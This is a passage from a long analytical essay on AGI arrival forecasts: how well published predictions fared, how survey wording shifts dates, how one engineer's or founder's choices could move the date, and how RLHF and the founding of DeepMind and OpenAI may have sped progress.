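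One prominent scenario, AI 2027, predicted faster progress than occurred, but it was off by less than most panels, which predicted slower progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) gave each numerical prediction in their scenario a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. Overall, progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised the figure to about 75% in July, and Todd put it at 70–90% in October. The choice of average matters as much as the new data, because averaging over individual predictions instead of categories already gave 75% in February. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, they had expected a score of 85% by mid-2025, and the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded their forecast.

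### Tests and the world outside them

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how well AI would do on tests and, with some exceptions, overestimated how quickly that would change anything else. Open Philanthropy published an analysis of an earlier Metaculus tournament with prize money, in which participants underestimated test scores and overestimated computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, grants that people who predicted rapid improvement were clearly right, but asks where the growth and job losses are. But most forecasters, including Todd, had expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now.

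The early forecasts might look worse if they were scored on real work instead of tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's internal data on the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. Between June and October 2026, that length grew far more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart implied. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, where METR found its doubling, because Anthropic had not released equally detailed figures. His account is also hard to reconcile with revenue, which was higher than almost anyone had forecast.

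Some of the best-known predictions about AI were much too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five by September 2026, and four had failed:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021.
- Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.
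- Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to be writing 90% of code by then.

The anonymously written site selects the most attention-grabbing claims, so its 20% success rate doesn't show how accurate forecasts are in general. Amodei may also have been wrong by months instead of years, at least about his own company. Observer (2026) quotes the head of Anthropic's coding product as saying in January 2026 that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, although Anthropic later gave a figure of over 80% for May.

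Older and more systematic records are mixed. A 2015 study by Armstrong and Sotala, cited by Sarma and colleagues, examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and found that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from amateurs' and from earlier ones that had already failed. But Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the dates that 352 researchers had given in 2016 for 32 narrower milestones. By the time of that check, AI could write school essays but still couldn't fold laundry, and the article concluded that the researchers had got the overall pace about right.

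Kokotajlo's 2021 essay on the five years ahead was unusually accurate, but it got some things wrong. *Introducing AI 2027* recounts that AI beat people at the strategy game Diplomacy in 2022, three years earlier than he expected, and that the rise in AI propaganda he predicted never came.

### How the wording moves the answer

Survey dates depend heavily on the question, as the 69-year gap between tasks and occupations in Grace and colleagues' survey showed. Sarma and colleagues write that a different framing can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. For example, Grace and colleagues asked some people for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, and others for the chance by a particular year. Someone with a settled view could answer both consistently, but the second form tends to produce later dates.

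The answers are also unstable over time. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys by AI Impacts, the forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for every occupation becoming automatable moved 48 years earlier. AI improved a good deal in that year, but not enough to explain a 48-year shift. Many respondents had probably never thought hard about the question and were guessing.

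The surveyed researchers may also not have checked whether their answers to different questions were consistent. AI Impacts' more recent date for machines outdoing people at every task is 2042, twelve years before the researchers expected AI to solve a Millennium-class problem. AI could in principle outdo people at every task and still fail to solve a problem that people had also failed to solve, but twelve years is a long gap between the two.

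### One group changes its mind, twice

The AI Futures Project publishes the reasons for its revisions, so readers can see what changes a forecast. The table gives the dates by which Kokotajlo and Lifland put the chance of TED-AI at 50%. Except for the last two rows, the dates come from the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The April 2026 dates are calculated from the shift of about a year and a half that the group announced in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

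| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | *AI 2027* published |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Lifland: corrections to the model, and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Progress slower than in the scenario; first results of a new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | New model complete |
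| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster growth in METR's task lengths; better coding agents |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 | 35–65% chance before 2028 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

New data explains only part of the April change. METR had revised its test suite, and newly tested models kept to the fast trend, so both forecasters shortened their estimate of the time it takes for the length of tasks AI can complete to double, from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo had also thought that AI would need to complete three-year tasks with 80% reliability before it could replace a company's programmers. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he reduced this to one year. With a doubling every four months, that judgement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

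In August, the AI Futures Project reported somewhat more confidence in its dates because its model and evidence had improved. Less than three months later, METR's assessment produced a result that the model had not predicted. AI's contribution to software research had been one of the measures behind *AI 2027*'s forecast in the February grading, but by November METR's figures put it ahead. The AI Futures Project made the first estimate itself, while the second came from inside one company, and part of the change probably reflects how little outsiders had been able to see.

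Newspapers made the winter revision look bigger than it was. Several compared 2027, previously the group's most likely year, with the median of the new forecast. The most likely year and the median differ when a distribution has a long tail. If AGI has a 20% chance of arriving each year until it does, the most likely year is the first, but the median wait is about three years. Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025.

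Politicians also read too much into single events. After the disappointing launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, two White House advisers, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, dismissed the warnings about AI, and Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI effectively disproved (Lovely, *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo*, a Slovenian translation of an MIT Technology Review article). The rush towards 2027 this November deserves some of the same suspicion because it also relies largely on one event, a redacted report about one company.

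Good forecasts should move in both directions, unpredictably, because a forecaster who expects to raise a probability next month should raise it today. Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025 (2060, 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032, 2031), which is more worrying than the later reversals because it suggests that he was slow to take in the evidence. But dates that go back and forth by three years within a year and a half cannot be accurate to the nearest year. Kokotajlo's date is now roughly where it was when *AI 2027* came out. Sarma and colleagues regard the general movement towards earlier dates as a robust signal and predictions of particular years as a weak one, which fits this history.

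### What the dates take for granted

Most forecasts with early dates assume no deliberate slowdown, though Lifland and colleagues assume only that there won't be a substantial one. Forecasters who simply extend a trend often make this assumption without saying so, because the trend comes from years when the leading companies were going as fast as they could. Mowshowitz points out that timelines would get longer if companies or governments acted together to limit the pace.

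To turn such a forecast into an overall one, someone has to estimate how likely a slowdown is. Suppose that AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2028 without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one, and that the chance of a slowdown is 30%. The overall chance is

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 42% + 6% = 48%

Two forecasters who agree about everything could publish different figures, one the 60% and the other the 48%. If the chance of a slowdown rose to 50%, the overall figure would drop to 40%, even if nobody had learned anything new about the technology. Readers also can't infer a forecaster's assumptions from the overall figure alone, because someone who thinks slowdowns achieve nothing, and gives 48% with or without one, would publish the same number.

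A forecast that AGI will arrive soon if nobody acts is therefore no evidence that the date is fixed. A doctor who warns that an untreated infection will kill a patient within a week does not mean that treatment is useless. In the example above, the forecaster thinks AGI will probably arrive by 2028 if nobody acts, but also that a slowdown would cut the chance of this by two-thirds. An early date does rule out some measures, since a treaty that takes four years to negotiate can't delay a system that is two years away.

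Even two conditional forecasts, one with a slowdown and one without, may give the wrong idea of how much a slowdown would do. Governments are more likely to step in when AI is advancing quickly. Suppose that fast and slow technical progress are equally likely:

| | Fast progress | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that governments impose a slowdown | 50% | 10% |
| Chance of AGI by 2028 if they don't | 90% | 30% |
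| Chance of AGI by 2028 if they do | 40% | 10% |

Slowdowns again happen 30% of the time. Averaged over both kinds of progress, imposing a slowdown lowers the chance of AGI by 2028 from 60% to 25%, a fall of 35 points. But AGI arrives by 2028 in 35% of the futures that contain a slowdown and in 51% of those that don't, a gap of only 16 points. This comparison understates the effect by more than half because most slowdowns happen where AGI was close anyway. A forecaster who wants to inform a decision has to estimate what would happen if someone imposed the slowdown regardless of how fast AI was progressing.

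The condition is often vague because forecasters rarely say what counts as a "substantial" slowdown. Presumably a two-year international halt would count and a two-week pause at one company would not. If 2027 ends without an SAR, people will be able to argue about whether the forecast was wrong or its condition wasn't met.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

People act on forecasts, and their actions can make the forecasts come true or fail. Sarma and colleagues write that predictions of rapid progress attract money and talent, which speeds up development, but can also alarm regulators. They add that predictions of slow progress may discourage investors.

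Their main example of a self-fulfilling forecast is Moore's Law, Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Chip makers came to treat it as a schedule, and their trade association built its technology plans around it. Every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep pace. Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

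Lifland and colleagues, who published their forecast together with a call for a pause, hope for a self-defeating one. A forecaster can allow for such reactions. With the earlier numbers, each extra percentage point in the chance of a slowdown takes 0.4 points off the chance of AGI by 2028. Suppose that the public reacts so strongly that the chance of a slowdown always equals the published chance of AGI, *f*. The only forecast that remains correct after publication satisfies

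*f* = 0.6 − 0.4 × *f*

which gives *f* ≈ 43%. Anyone who published 60% would provoke enough of a reaction to bring the true chance down to 36%, and would look like an alarmist for having been heard. In practice nobody knows how the public will react, or whether investors will react more strongly than regulators.

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, takes a more hostile view of AGI predictions, based on statements and documents from the field's leaders. Ordinary hype about a technology is short-lived because customers and investors soon see whether it works. "Deep hype" is the promise that civilisation will be transformed at some vague point in the future. Nobody can check this now, and the uncertainty keeps attention and money flowing for much longer. Investors and engineers then treat an imagined machine as an established scientific prospect, and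 help to bring it into being by organising their work around it. Belsunces Gonçalves adds that deep hype makes AGI seem inevitable and regulation seem obsolete. Warnings of catastrophe can have the same effect, since they let investors present extreme risk-taking as a duty to humanity.

The best reply to the charge that the forecasts are mostly hype is that many now have dates and numbers, and people have checked them. If they were mostly hype, they should have mostly been too early. Todd found this only among company leaders, and only slightly. The forecast of an SAR in 2027 is also much easier to prove wrong than a promise about the distant future, even though its condition is loosely worded.

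The forecasts' record shows that these predictions can be tested, but it doesn't rule out that they help to cause what they predict. AI may have beaten the forecasts partly because investors believed the boldest ones and paid for the data centres. Belief is not enough by itself. Hinton expected AI to replace radiologists, and they still have their jobs. But if money and confidence do bring AGI closer, no particular arrival date is inevitable, and investors would delay AGI if they lost confidence.

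## Does one researcher's choice move the date?

A capable but not famous engineer who thinks AGI is coming too soon may wonder whether declining a job offer from a frontier laboratory, one of the few companies that train the most advanced AI models, would delay AGI. She could also take the job and leave later. On plausible assumptions, her choice moves the date by between a few minutes and several hours. People disagree about whether such a small shift matters, and a few researchers may have had much larger effects.

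### If she declines, will someone else do the work?

A surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations adds fewer than 100 to the number of lives saved, because another surgeon would probably have taken the job if she had not. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours made this argument one of its key ideas when it started. Engineers can use it to excuse working at a frontier laboratory ("if I don't, someone else will") or to conclude that there is no point in declining such work.

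In the 80,000 Hours article *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), co-founder Benjamin Todd rejected both uses in most circumstances. The replaceability argument shows that a person's true effect is smaller than it looks, but not how much smaller. If a job seems to do a lot of harm and its true effect is half as large, Todd writes, that is still a lot of harm. He also thinks that when someone turns down a skilled job, the employer often leaves it unfilled because no suitable substitute is available.

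Some employers don't have a fixed number of posts to fill. In *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Kuhn gives the example of the trading firm Jane Street, which hires as many qualified people as it can find. Someone who joins such a firm doesn't take anyone else's place, so if they decline, the firm has one fewer employee. If frontier laboratories hire this way, nobody else will fill the place of an engineer who turns down a job.

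Even when a laboratory fills the post, AI research as a whole may still lose a worker. If the replacement comes from a rival, the rival has a vacancy, which it may fill from a third company. The chain ends when a company hires someone who would otherwise have worked outside AI research, or when it leaves a post empty and the field is one worker short. The field also doesn't lose a worker if the engineer turns down one frontier laboratory to join another.

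Replaceability also affects how people assign blame. Wu and Gerstenberg, in *If not me, then who?*, model judgements of responsibility as mental simulations of what would have happened if someone else had been in the person's place. That may explain why "someone else would do it" is such an appealing excuse, but the engineer can't use the model to estimate how much her replacement would do.

### What simultaneous invention shows

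Inventors have often arrived at the same idea at about the same time. Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent in February 1876, a few hours before his competitor Elisha Gray reached the patent office. In 1922, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed nearly 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and the theory of natural selection. The sociologist Robert Merton had collected 264 cases by 1961 (some accounts say 261). The researcher Simonton later found 1,434, which took him a decade of searching by hand, according to *Is Science Inevitable?* (2025).

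*Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts that many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death, but other scientists made them again. Based on such cases, Merton proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, meaning discoveries made independently by more than one scientist, and that the ones made only once need explaining. Lemley makes a similar claim about technology in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, citing surveys in which two or more teams had invented almost every significant new technology at nearly the same time.

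Brian Potter offers an explanation in an article excerpted in (Roughly) Daily's *Great minds think alike* (2025). Once people understood electricity, many of them thought of using it to send signals or make light. Important problems also attract many people, who draw on the same available materials and methods. Both conditions hold at the frontier of AI, where several well-funded companies are trying to improve similar models.

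Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* objects that the lists prove independent discovery happens but not how often, because they leave out discoveries made only once. Studies that count those too find low rates. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that someone had already beaten them to their current result. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the chance of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5%. In structural biology, where researchers deposit their findings in a shared database before publication, more than one team had worked on 2.9% of proteins. For US patents, the rate was about 0.02%.

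Clancy uses these rates to estimate how likely a dropped idea is to stay unpublished. If others have a 2–3% chance of publishing it each year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody will have done so after 20 years. When scientists cannot read each other's work, their research does seem to diverge. During the First World War, papers from the two sides became less alike every year. After the Cold War, insights from Soviet mathematicians helped the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis with a problem that had stumped him for two decades.

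But important ideas attract more people. The most popular group of proteins in one dataset drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. If the yearly chance of someone else making an important discovery is 10%, the chance that nobody makes it within 20 years falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that the major ideas in a field would probably be found without any particular researcher, but more minor ones might not be. Ideas are most likely to go undiscovered when nobody recognises their importance in advance.

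Recent work on major breakthroughs also finds many simultaneous discoveries. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) identifies 64 of 80 annotated papers as simultaneous discoveries, but only 34 of those were independent. In the other 30, the same authors had spread their findings over several publications.

A discovery can be almost inevitable within 20 years and still come too late to matter if AGI is forecast to arrive in three. If there is a 10% chance each year that someone else will have the same idea, there is a 73% chance that nobody will have it within three years. The yearly chance is probably much higher in AI because so many people are working on the same models, and a different idea might also do the same job. But to replace a researcher's idea within three months on average, rivals would have to find ideas like it at a rate of four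 a year, and the historical evidence doesn't show that they do.

Merton acknowledged a limit to his theory in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963). He argued that a discovery is inevitable only if enough competent people work on the problem, and that nobody knows how many are enough. Historians rarely see the people who tried to solve it and failed. If the number of researchers falls far enough, the discovery may not come for a long time.

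### An 80-minute delay

Most researchers never have a single idea on which the date of AGI depends. They fix bugs, run experiments and improve data, and their combined work moves the field forward. Economists often describe this with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995):

d*A*/d*t* = *θ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^*φ*

Here *A* is the level of technology, for example how efficiently algorithms use compute, and d*A*/d*t* is how fast it rises. *L* is the amount of research labour, and *θ* is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent *φ* measures how past progress affects further progress. It is positive if earlier discoveries help researchers and negative if ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. The exponent *λ* measures how much faster progress becomes when more people work at once. It is usually below one because researchers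 duplicate each other's work, so the equation already accounts for simultaneous invention.

Suppose that AGI arrives when *A* reaches a certain level. With or without the engineer, the field has to cover the same distance, so *φ* drops out of the comparison and the time required is proportional to 1/*L*^*λ*. If she supplies a small share *s* of all research labour, and a replacement would do a fraction *r* of her work, her absence delays AGI by roughly

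delay ≈ *T* × *λ* × *s* × (1 − *r*)

where *T* is the time left until AGI. The numbers below are assumptions chosen to show the scale, since nobody has measured them:

- The field has 10,000 equally productive researchers, so *s* is 1/10,000.
- The exponent *λ* is 0.5.
- AGI is three years away, and she would have worked for all of that time.
- All progress comes from research.

If nobody replaces her, the delay is 3 × 0.5 ÷ 10,000 = 0.00015 years, or about 80 minutes. If a replacement does 90% of her work, the delay is about 8 minutes. When she joins, the date moves earlier by the same amounts.

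The delay is longer when a researcher's talent is scarce, because such a researcher is harder to replace and may also do far more than an equal share of the work. If nobody replaces someone who contributes as much as ten average researchers, the date moves by about 13 hours. Merton similarly described a scientific genius as the equivalent of a considerable number of lesser scientists, who together would eventually make the same discoveries.

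A shortage of compute makes the delay shorter. Cotra's simple model gives labour and experiment compute equal weight, hence the exponent of 0.5 used here. If experiments are the main constraint and the exponent on labour is only 0.1, the delay falls to 16 minutes, because the engineer's colleagues can use the computing time she would have used. If the exponent is 0.5 but half of all progress comes from larger training runs that will happen anyway, her absence slows only the other half, and the delay is about 40 minutes.

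How AI changes her importance depends on how it helps. If it makes every human researcher ten times as productive, her share of the total is still one in 10,000, because everyone else's output grows as much as hers. If AI systems work alongside people as additional researchers and supply nine-tenths of all research labour, her share falls to one in 100,000 and the delay to 8 minutes. Anthropic's staff told METR that they use AI mainly as an assistant, which is closer to the first case, but full automation would take her share towards zero. AI could also reduce the delay by shortening the time left. If it brings AGI to within one year, the delay is only 26 minutes even if her share is unchanged.

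| What changes from the basic example | Delay if she is absent |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 minutes |
| A replacement does 90% of her work | 8 minutes |
| Half of progress comes from compute that grows anyway | 40 minutes |
| The exponent on labour is 0.1 | 16 minutes |
| AI systems supply nine-tenths of research labour | 8 minutes |
| AGI is one year away | 26 minutes |
| She does the work of ten average researchers | 13 hours |
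| Only her laboratory's progress counts, and it has 1,000 researchers | 13 hours |

If these changes combine, an average researcher with a good replacement, in a field short of compute, might move the date by less than two minutes.

In this model, recursive self-improvement doesn't turn a small early delay into a large one. If the pace of progress depends only on the level of technology already reached, losing 80 minutes today makes everything afterwards happen 80 minutes later, however fast progress becomes. If progress speeds up because new data centres open on fixed dates, the delay shrinks, since researchers do the missed work faster.

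The equation leaves out how other people respond. A famous scientist or founder who resigns publicly might change a company's policy or persuade colleagues to leave, but the effect would come from influence rather than lost labour. An ordinary engineer can have a little influence too, by warning friends against a job or arguing for caution inside the company.

### Can 80 minutes matter?

A very small delay can still have large stakes because it affects everyone. Suppose, for illustration, that each year of delay lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people by one percentage point. An 80-minute delay would then lower that chance by about 1.5 in a million, saving 12,000 lives on average. With a replacement who does 90% of the work, the figure is 1,200. If delay does more harm than good, perhaps because AGI would have cured diseases, the engineer has just as strong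 a reason to join.

Many people find this kind of reasoning suspicious. They say the catastrophe either happens or it doesn't, and 80 minutes will almost certainly not affect the outcome. Philosophers have debated the same problem with buying meat.

Shelly Kagan defended small contributions in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011). Suppose that a butcher orders chickens in crates of 25. Most customers who buy a chicken change nothing, but every twenty-fifth purchase prompts a new order. A customer who doesn't know how many chickens the butcher has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of causing the deaths of 25 more. On average, the purchase therefore costs one chicken its life:

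1/25 × 25 = 1

The same reasoning works for the engineer if progress comes in jumps. Suppose her company can start a major training run only at the beginning of a quarter, and any work unfinished by then has to wait three months. Losing 80 minutes will usually make no difference. But if she has no idea how close the work will come to the deadline, there is about a 1 in 1,700 chance that it will be late because of her. Multiplying that chance by three months gives an average delay of about 80 minutes again.

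Kagan's argument needs a correction here, because the effect of one more person differs from the average contribution. An equal share of the field's progress over three years is about 160 minutes per researcher. With an exponent of 0.5, losing one researcher delays progress by only half of that, or about 80 minutes.

Mark Budolfson raises a more serious objection in *The Inefficacy Objection to Consequentialism and the Problem with the Expected Consequences Response* (2019). He argues that real supply chains contain buffers. Shops throw away unsold meat, and suppliers don't adjust production to every small change in sales. The chance that one customer triggers a change may therefore be far smaller than 1 in 25, while the change itself is no larger. The expected effect would then be much smaller than the average effect, and the customer may have good reason to think so.

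AI companies also have buffers. A team may finish its work three weeks before the chips for a training run are free, or a company may hold back a finished model until a planned launch. If the engineer's team always finishes with weeks to spare, her departure will probably not delay the next run.

Buffers eventually run out, though. In *Against Inefficacy Objections* (2019), the economist Steven McMullen and the philosopher Matthew Halteman reply to Budolfson that businesses track their sales closely and adjust to them, so one customer's expected effect is still substantial. A research manager who sees a team working slightly more slowly may likewise schedule the next run later or give it a smaller goal. And if losing 1,000 engineers would delay AGI noticeably but the first 50 departures would have no effect, each of the other 950 must account, on average, for more than a thousandth of the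 delay. An engineer who doesn't know whether she would be among the first 50 to leave cannot assume that her effect would be zero.

In *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011), Julia Nefsky argues that Kagan has not shown that every such case must have a threshold where a single act makes the difference. When many people each add a tiny amount of harm, the total may be terrible even though no single addition makes anyone noticeably worse off. This is less of a problem for arrival dates, which can move by minutes whether or not anyone notices. It matters more for the consequences of a delay, since nobody knows whether 80 extra minutes would make people any safer.

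Budolfson's objection gives the engineer a reason to lower the estimate, but she would need evidence about her own company's buffers to lower it to zero. Her uncertainty about whether delay is good is probably a bigger problem. If she thinks a delay is almost as likely to do harm as good, most of those 12,000 expected lives cancel out. She may then reasonably decide on other grounds, such as whether she would be willing to defend the work in public.

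### When safety research speeds up AI

Some engineers join frontier laboratories to make AI safer, and their work may also make it more capable. The best-known example of such work is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. Paul Christiano and colleagues from OpenAI and DeepMind developed an influential version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They wanted AI to pursue goals that people can recognise but can't easily write down.

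It also made language models much more useful. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained with the method to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Later that year, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had also trained with RLHF, and investment in AI rose sharply.

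Christiano defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that researchers needed a basic method like this before they could study harder problems, such as how to supervise AI when people can't judge its answers. He thought RLHF had added little to companies' income at that point, since training on examples of good answers worked nearly as well. He also argued that the more valuable the method became, the more certain it was that others would have developed it anyway. And he thought that if nobody had made the models easier to use, people would have underestimated them for longer, then caught up more suddenly.

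Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, mostly thanks to RLHF. He also doubted that others were about to do the same, because the only other company he knew of that had built a comparable system was Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily try, and that training on good example dialogues would have had a similar effect.

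The historical evidence is mixed. DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot that also learned from human feedback, two months before ChatGPT came out, so OpenAI's lead in the technique was short. But DeepMind's researchers had co-written the 2017 paper, so Sparrow is weak evidence that someone else would have invented the method independently. OpenAI's comparison of a smaller model with GPT-3 doesn't show how much human feedback added, because OpenAI had first trained the smaller model on answers written by people, a technique Christiano considered nearly as good.

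A rough calculation shows why the dispute matters. Suppose that RLHF brought the surge of investment forward by six months, and that this made progress 20% faster during those months. AGI would then arrive about five weeks sooner, which is more than 600 times the effect of the average engineer in the earlier example. If Christiano is right that ordinary training would have produced nearly the same chatbot at nearly the same time, the effect might be a few days. Several people developed the method, so none of them would be responsible for the whole effect.

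In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika suggest judging such work by how much it improves safety relative to general capability. That comparison looks favourable for most safety researchers. Suppose the engineer would join 500 people working on safety, a fifth of her effort would also help the 10,000 working on capabilities, and the exponent is again 0.5. Over three years she would bring AGI forward by about 16 minutes, but add as much safety research as the whole group would otherwise complete in 26 hours. This calculation does not apply to a method that could turn a laboratory prototype into a popular product. Before working on such a method, she would need to ask how soon someone else would develop it, and whether it would improve safety enough to justify bringing AGI forward by weeks.

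## Have founders, funders and campaigners moved the date?

A founder can affect when advanced AI arrives more than an ordinary engineer, because a new company brings together hundreds of engineers and may provoke its rivals into hiring hundreds more. Founders have probably brought advanced AI forward by months, and perhaps by a year or more. Campaigners try to persuade many people to slow down at the same time. They have changed what companies and politicians say about AI, but nobody has shown that they have delayed it by nearly as much.

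### DeepMind and its first investor

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI, a goal that most researchers and investors then thought far-fetched. Their first major backer was Peter Thiel, an early investor in Facebook. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who had spent years warning that superintelligence could destroy humanity, helped introduce them to Thiel, as Alton recounts in *The end is nigh*.

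Thiel was comfortable investing in DeepMind partly because the investment was so unfashionable. By late 2012 he had decided not to invest more because the company had become too expensive and too mainstream for him, according to *Book review: The Infinity Machine*, a discussion of Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of DeepMind.

His change of mind gives some idea of how long other investors would have taken. Google started a neural-network team, Google Brain, in 2011 and bought Geoffrey Hinton's start-up in 2013, and Facebook opened an AI laboratory later that year. If Thiel had refused in 2010, DeepMind's founders might have lost two or three years looking for money, or gone to work for one of these companies. The field would have lost less time, since university researchers were already making rapid progress with neural networks. But neither Google Brain nor Facebook had set out to build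 AGI, and it is hard to say when another well-funded group would have done so.

### OpenAI and the fear of Google

DeepMind, which sold itself to Google in 2014 when money ran short, may have moved the date most by frightening other people into founding a rival, OpenAI. In May 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first" (Internal Tech Emails, *Elon Musk and OpenAI*). Two of OpenAI's other founders later wrote that Musk feared Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship" (Transformer, *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*).

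Altman's argument leaves out timing. Even if someone was bound to build AGI, a second laboratory competing with the first could make it arrive sooner. Christiano wrote more generally, in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, that the main effect anyone has in most of science and engineering is to make things happen sooner.

Musk had no obvious substitute as a donor. In October 2015, Altman suggested that Musk start with a $100 million commitment. Bill Gates had not yet committed, and Altman expected Mark Zuckerberg to decline because Facebook had its own laboratory, according to The Verge. But OpenAI managed with less from Musk than Altman had hoped for. By its own account, it received under $45 million from him and over $90 million from other donors. Musk left the board in 2018, and Microsoft invested $1 billion the following year.

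At first, OpenAI mostly redistributed existing talent. Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to all of OpenAI's recruits, which suggests that many of them would otherwise have done similar work elsewhere. OpenAI's own contribution was a willingness to bet on larger models. GPT-3, published in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), about ten times as many as the largest comparable model before it.

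Google's researchers had more computing power but less faith in scaling up models. In a comment on *Are we in an AI overhang*, the writer Gwern argued that Google Brain was too practical to bet so much money on it, and that DeepMind's Hassabis expected AGI to require recreating the brain module by module. According to the review of Mallaby's book, too, DeepMind underestimated the value of larger models around 2019.

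Other companies were closer than this suggests. Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had reported in 2017 that errors fall predictably as models and datasets grow. Between October 2018 and February 2020, the largest language models published outside OpenAI grew fiftyfold, from Google's BERT to Microsoft's Turing-NLG. At that pace, another company would have built a model the size of GPT-3 around the end of 2020. It might well have taken longer, since each step cost more and some of this growth was a response to OpenAI's GPT-2.

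Rivals caught up with GPT-3 quickly. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* found that DeepMind produced a better model, Gopher, within seven months, and that Meta released a model as good as GPT-3 to other researchers after 23 months. About two years after GPT-3, Gwern observed in *Scaling hypothesis revisited* that people now treated the benefits of size as "boringly obvious".

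The seven-month gap between GPT-3 and Gopher understates OpenAI's lead, because DeepMind already knew that GPT-3 worked. The guess in the Rethink Priorities study is that this knowledge brought work on large language models at DeepMind and Google forward by six months, with a 90% range of one to 18 months. On that guess, without GPT-3, DeepMind would have built Gopher about 13 months after GPT-3's actual release, with a range of eight to 25 months. The effect on when AGI arrives would be smaller if something else, such as the supply of chips, was also holding it back.

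### Did the warnings backfire?

In February 2023, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been "critical in the decision to start openai". Smoking Robot (2023) reproduces the post and treats it as a retort, since Yudkowsky had been blaming people like Altman for humanity's likely doom.

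Other evidence supports parts of the remark, though it was probably meant to sting. Besides Thiel, DeepMind's early investors included Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype whom Yudkowsky's writing had convinced of the danger, and Musk, who said he wanted to keep an eye on the technology. In 2014, Musk recommended *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of AI, and the next year he helped found OpenAI.

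Yudkowsky moved the date only if these people needed him. Legg had written a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence before DeepMind existed, so he hardly needed Yudkowsky to interest him in the subject. He and Hassabis did need an investor, but they might have found one later without the introduction. The case for Yudkowsky's influence on OpenAI is stronger. Google was plainly ahead in AI, but that gave people little reason to fear a "dictatorship" unless they expected AI to become enormously powerful. Altman's testimony is the main direct evidence that Yudkowsky supplied this expectation, and Altman cannot be sure what he would have done without him.

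The same fears influenced OpenAI's plans for releasing its technology. In a November 2015 email published by OpenAI, Altman planned bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. A warning could therefore lead people to found another competitor and to run it more cautiously.

### How much did ChatGPT bring forward?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google's managers reportedly declared a "code red", and less than ten weeks later the company launched a test version of its own chatbot, Bard (Bove, 2023, *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play*).

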